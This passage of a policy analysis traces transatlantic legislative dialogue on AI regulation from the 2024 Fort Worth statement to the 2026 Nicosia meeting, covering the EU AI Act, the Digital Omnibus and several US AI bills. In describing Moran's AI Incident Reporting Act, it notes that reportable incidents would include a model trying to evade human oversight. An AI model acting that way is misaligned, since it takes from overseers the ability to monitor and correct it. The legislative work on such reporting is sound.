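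Finally, the members promised to address the shortage of cybersecurity workers and wrote that their countries "must train a new generation of cybersecurity and AI experts". They wanted this training to extend beyond universities to "vocational schools and non-traditional forms of learning". This is the most practical part of the passage, but the signatories had limited power over training. EU countries run their own education systems, as American states largely do, so Parliament and Congress could fund and encourage courses but not redesign them.

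The statement does not mention the AI Act, which had entered into force three months earlier. It also does not mention any American bill, such as the one the House Science Committee approved in September to create a federal centre for evaluating AI systems. It contains no duties for developers and nothing on testing advanced models or on the EU platform rules. The members came closest to the platform rules when they promised to resolve "all transatlantic trade irritants", which could cover digital rules but also steel and aluminium.

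### How much more the officials had agreed

Seven months earlier, on 4 and 5 April 2024, the TTC had held its last meeting, in Leuven, in the same week as the AmCham dinner. Officials were able to go further there. In the statement published by USTR, they reaffirmed the risk-based approach and agreed that "transparency and risk mitigation are key elements" of safe AI.

They also encouraged companies with advanced models to apply the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 had drawn up in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. The European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. The Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Biden administration had set up the Institute to evaluate such models.

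The officials expected this work to help carry out the joint roadmap of 2022, which they now called essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between the two regulatory systems. They had also updated their list of agreed definitions of AI terms. They called on platforms to protect their users and supported research into harms such as online abuse of women.

The TTC's Leuven passage on AI, like the Fort Worth statement, does not name the AI Act or Biden's order, and nothing in the passage bound a company. But it gave specific institutions specific tasks, and an outsider could later check whether they had done them. Little in the Fort Worth text can be checked this way. One could measure whether spending on cybersecurity rose, but not whether AI had become more human-centric.

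### Agreement or avoidance?

The Fort Worth wording may reflect real agreement. This reading is convincing on cybersecurity and training, where the two sides differed little and members described problems that both sides had. Even "human-centric" may have been more than politeness to the Europeans. In December 2024 the House's bipartisan task force on AI recommended keeping humans at the center of AI policy, along with an incremental approach that relied on existing regulators in each sector. An American member could therefore sincerely support human-centric AI without wanting anything like the AI Act.

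That same fact supports the other reading, that the wording avoided the dispute over regulation. If the phrase fits both approaches, agreeing on it does not bring them any closer. The members also left out the risk-based principle, which American officials had accepted in 2021 and again that April. The Europeans are unlikely to have forgotten the principle, since Benifei, who had become chair of their delegation that autumn, had helped negotiate the act. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. Praising testing or reporting duties would have put Moran at odds with a president-elect of his own party within days of the election.

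The members were more specific about Ukraine. They gave the exact size of the loans to the country and supported its use of long-range Western weapons inside Russia, which was a politically risky position at the time.

The members did not mention the AI Act by name, but this proves little, because they named no EU or US statute anywhere in the statement, even when they discussed subsidies for renewable energy. They were writing about two wars and a change of government, and may have used whatever text on AI the staff could agree on quickly. Without the drafts, it is impossible to know whether anyone proposed stronger language that was rejected.

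Each reading seems right about a different part of the passage. The sentences on cyberdefence and training probably record what the members agreed on. The opening commitment looks more like avoidance, mainly because a more precise principle was available and American officials had already signed it twice.

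## 2025–2026: Warsaw, Nicosia and the dispute over EU digital rules

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 made work harder for Benifei and Moran, who had already led the two sides of the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD) at Fort Worth. Trump's administration treated the EU's digital rules, one of which Benifei had helped write, as a trade grievance, and Moran belonged to the president's party.

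### The two co-chairs on AI

Benifei works on both trade and digital law. He coordinates the Social Democrats on Parliament's trade committee and is a substitute on the internal market and legal affairs committees, according to his Delphi Forum speaker biography, *Brando Benifei*. On 10 June 2026, nine days before the Nicosia meeting, he warned that AI carried risks for democracy, such as deepfakes that spread disinformation. He also called for an EU app for citizen participation, according to Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026).

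In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. The Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The interview covered the gaps this left, the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from a model's developer to its users, and the case for a new European approach.

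Moran does not seem to have commented publicly on the AI Act. In an autumn 2025 interview with the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, he talked mostly about Russia, China and alliances. He said the transatlantic relationship needed a "reset" and compared it to a marriage "going through a little counseling".

On 25 June 2026, five days after the Nicosia meeting, Rep. Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office argued that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Companies would have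 seven days to report, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that reportable incidents would include attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

The AI Act, Benifei's own law, similarly requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. It defines these mainly by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Moran's bill goes further in one respect, as it would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities before they hurt anyone. There is no evidence that the TLD inspired the bill, and five days would have been a short time to draft it.

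Moran and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, have also sponsored the TRAIN Act. It would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work, according to the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker. The AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data.

### Warsaw, June 2025

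In spring 2025, soon after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Benifei led a group of MEPs to Washington, partly to prepare for the next TLD. They planned to meet the House committee on strategic competition with China, the new leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee and members of the House's EU Caucus, according to a Parliament release carried by Biblioteca Cibeles, *MEPs travel to Washington DC to discuss transatlantic relations with US counterparts*.

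The 90th meeting took place on 14 and 15 June in the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament. The EU's ambassador to Washington and a GE HealthCare executive representing American business addressed the opening session on trade, according to AmCham EU's *Stressing why strong transatlantic ties matter in Warsaw* (2025). Neither the full agenda nor a joint statement seems to be available, so it is unclear whether the members discussed AI or repeated the Fort Worth commitment to its "human-centric" development.

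They had reason to discuss it, because three weeks before the Warsaw meeting the House, the American delegates' own chamber, had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting a federal law in their place. The original committee text, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed in May, covered any state law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

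Benifei and Moran shared a panel in Washington on 23 July, at a Transatlantic Policy Network conference. The network's AI-generated summary of the panel in *TPN Update Special Edition Transatlantic Week 2025* (2025) covers political divisions and China's economic coercion but not AI. A separate session that day covered the two sides' "diverging approaches" to AI. Its speakers included Republican Darrell Issa and Democrat Ted Lieu, but no member of the European Parliament. Benifei's other session was about trade.

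### What the two sides were arguing about

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's objections to EU digital rules at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised the Digital Services Act by name.

The EU and the United States settled part of their trade conflict that summer. According to the European Parliament, they reached a political agreement on tariffs, the Turnberry Deal, in July and outlined it in a joint statement in August. In the statement, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American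 AI chips.

The negotiators did not name the AI Act or the platform laws, or explain who would decide whether a barrier was unjustified. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations".

The conflict worsened in December. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

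Among other complaints, American critics say that the EU targets American companies. The Committee for Justice, a conservative advocacy group, made this argument about a House Judiciary Committee hearing, accusing the EU of using its platform rules to punish US firms and favour European ones. The complaint has some force because six of the seven companies that the Commission had named as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act by the end of 2024 belonged to American groups. The seventh was China's ByteDance. The European answer is that the thresholds depend on size and apply to everyone, which is true but does not reduce the burden on American companies.

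The group also described the rules as censorship. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks, including those to elections and public debate, and critics fear that the platforms will suppress lawful speech to be safe. Supporters reply that the platforms choose their own measures and that users can challenge the decision when a post is removed. The disagreement is partly about how much to trust regulators and companies, so better drafting alone would probably not resolve it.

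A third complaint, more directly about AI, came from Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing that excessive regulation had left Europe "woefully behind in key digital sectors", according to TechTarget. He also noted that Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia had introduced AI regulations resembling Europe's. Gross, a reporter for Colorado Newsline, found in September 2025 that some US legislators saw the AI Act as a model and others as a warning.

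The AI Act does not convincingly explain Europe's lag in AI. The German Marshall Fund points out in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* that many of the act's provisions had not taken effect. It attributes more of the problem to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and access to talent, data and computing power. The act could still impose costs later, and the Commission itself was worried enough about them to propose changes.

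### The EU loosens its law while Congress drafts one

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged.

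Supporters of the changes thought they would lighten the burden and improve enforcement, while civil society groups thought the Commission was undermining rights it had championed. The part on AI, known as the AI Omnibus, is now in force, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European companies and governments had their own reasons to want one, including technical standards that were not ready.

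In the United States, the argument was mainly about who should regulate. Thierer, a policy analyst who testified to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, urged Congress to override state laws to prevent a "regulatory cacophony". A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued that December, directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Republican senator Marsha Blackburn also argued for a single federal rulebook, but one that would end what she saw as Big Tech's exemption from a duty of care.

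A more detailed proposal came from the House on 4 June 2026, two weeks before the Nicosia meeting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

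Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, this time with Republican Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. These depend on the size of the developer, not on how someone uses an AI system, although the sponsors use the European-sounding term "risk-based". The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are a closer parallel.

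By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) that she and fellow Democrat Don Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. None of the federal proposals described here appears to have become law.

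The two sides had nevertheless moved closer on oversight of the most capable AI models. The EU already had a form of auditing and incident reporting for them, and prominent House Republicans, including the TLD's American co-chair, now wanted something similar. The two sides remained far apart on the platform rules and on ordinary uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### The end of the TTC's work

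At Fort Worth the legislators had asked for more digital cooperation through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The TTC does not appear to have met since Leuven in April 2024, and no one seems to have formally announced its end.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department also turned the US AI Safety Institute, which had agreed to a dialogue with the European AI Office, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the center's tasks is to guard against what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center can still compare tests of AI models with European officials, but it is no longer a natural partner for minimising differences between US and EU rules.

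When Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela named the G7, the G20, the United Nations, the OECD, the Council of Europe and a network of AI safety and security institutes as places for joint discussion. The list, as Soares reported it, did not include the TTC. Members broadly supported working with the United States and China on AI risks, but disagreed about how much to regulate at home. Some members wanted the liability directive back, but the Commission defended withdrawing it.

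### From the Puzder exchange to Nicosia

On 28 January 2026, five weeks after the entry bans, the delegation and the Foreign Affairs Committee met Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU. The European Parliament listed "AI and EU digital regulation" first among the subjects they raised, ahead of defence and trade, but did not publish the arguments. The delegation thus took the dispute directly to the administration, but this was not a meeting between legislators, and Puzder could not speak for Congress.

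Other contacts focused on different subjects. Moran and Costa joined a meeting of three European Parliament delegations in January about Ukraine and the transatlantic partnership. On 18 March, Benifei and Parliament's foreign affairs rapporteur on the United States began a two-day visit to Washington, where they planned to meet members of Congress, the US Trade Representative, businesses and think tanks. The European Parliament's *Delegation visit to Washington D.C. to meet Congress Members and stakeholders* (2026) lists Ukraine, the Middle East, trade and critical raw materials as the main topics, along with unnamed "others" that may have included AI.

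Parliament's committees took on more of the dispute over digital rules. In February, members of the special committee on the European Democracy Shield, which deals with threats to democracy, went to Washington and New York. Their French chair, Nathalie Loiseau, stressed "the importance of our sovereign choices" to the Americans, according to Tuida News' *Reinforcing transatlantic cooperation and addressing common digital challenges*. The Legal Affairs Committee planned a trip to Washington and Boston in late May to discuss AI, copyright and the effect of EU digital rules on US technology firms, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Week Ahead 25 – 31 May 2026*. Parliament counts committee exchanges as part of the TLD, and this trip was more clearly about AI regulation than any known TLD session of the period.

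Trade had also become less predictable. After the US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February against Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, Parliament stopped work on two customs duty laws that would carry out the EU's side of the Turnberry Deal. "Business as usual is not an option," said trade committee chair Bernd Lange in the European Parliament's *EU–US trade legislation*. The committee approved the laws in June, by 31 votes to 6 and 32 votes to 6, according to the European Parliament's *Trade Committee Approves Deal on EU-US Trade Agreement*.

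The 91st meeting followed in Nicosia on 19 and 20 June. At least four House members attended: Moran, fellow Texas Republican Craig Goldman, and Democrats Costa and Brendan Boyle. They also met the Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, to discuss energy, investment, defence and security, according to the Cyprus Mail.

The delegations adopted a joint statement, but neither its text nor a full agenda can be found online. It is therefore impossible to tell whether they addressed AI or the platform rules, or how their wording differed from 2024. The best substitute is a press release from the ECR Group, whose members welcomed commitments on foreign interference, the Middle East, economic security and critical raw materials. Belgium's Assita Kanko called for close cooperation to protect "critical digital infrastructure and public trust", and Poland's Arkadiusz Mularczyk linked critical minerals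 to technological innovation. Neither mentioned AI, but both were choosing what to emphasise, so the statement may still have covered it.

The members had put AI in the same paragraph as supply chains and cyberattacks at Fort Worth, so it could easily have appeared beside those themes in Nicosia. Discussing foreign interference would also have brought them close to the platform dispute. Both sides can condemn Russian disinformation, but Europeans see the Digital Services Act as one of the tools against it, while many Republicans consider the Act censorship.

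### A narrower dialogue on AI

The German Marshall Fund has proposed a way around some of these disagreements. In December 2025 it took three American state legislators to Paris and Brussels: Republican Doug Fiefia of Utah and Democrats Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. After talks with European lawmakers, officials and researchers, the fund recommended a regular AI dialogue on children's safety and "AI redlines", meaning uses of AI with unacceptable risks.

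On children's safety, legislators would compare ways to verify age without invading privacy, the effects of chatbots on children's mental health, and methods to detect and prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The red lines could include social scoring and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside organisation would run a public collection of laws, audit results and tests so legislators could learn from measures others had tried.

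The choice of subjects is sensible. The EU already bans social scoring, and American officials opposed forms of it that violate rights at the first TTC meeting. Child safety has support in both American parties. But legislators who agree that children need protection can still disagree about how much a platform should know about its users' ages, or whether a chatbot's developer should be liable for harm.

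The proposed participants are legislators from the EU, its member states and the American states. This group would include the American legislators who have passed the most AI laws, but not the House members who take part in the TLD. If Congress froze state laws on AI development, as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have done, state legislators could still discuss child safety but might have less to offer on advanced models.

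### After the midterms

The day after the Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Benifei declared Europe "ready to relaunch dialogue with the new Congress", in the words of the European Parliament. The dialogue had produced a joint statement in June, so "relaunch" suggests that he wanted more from the American side than he had been getting. His delegation discussed the election results on 9 November.

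Malte Lohan, the chief executive of AmCham EU, argued on 5 November that elections change the conversation but may not change the outcomes. He doubted that the shift of power in Congress would affect transatlantic relations in the short term. Trump remains president, and concern about EU rules for American companies is not confined to Republicans.

The TLD's leadership may also change when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Moran replaced Costa as co-chair after the Republicans took the House in the 2022 elections, so a Democrat will probably replace Moran if the same custom holds. The last two meetings took place in Europe, so the United States would be the natural host for the 92nd, but the delegations do not appear to have announced a date or a place.
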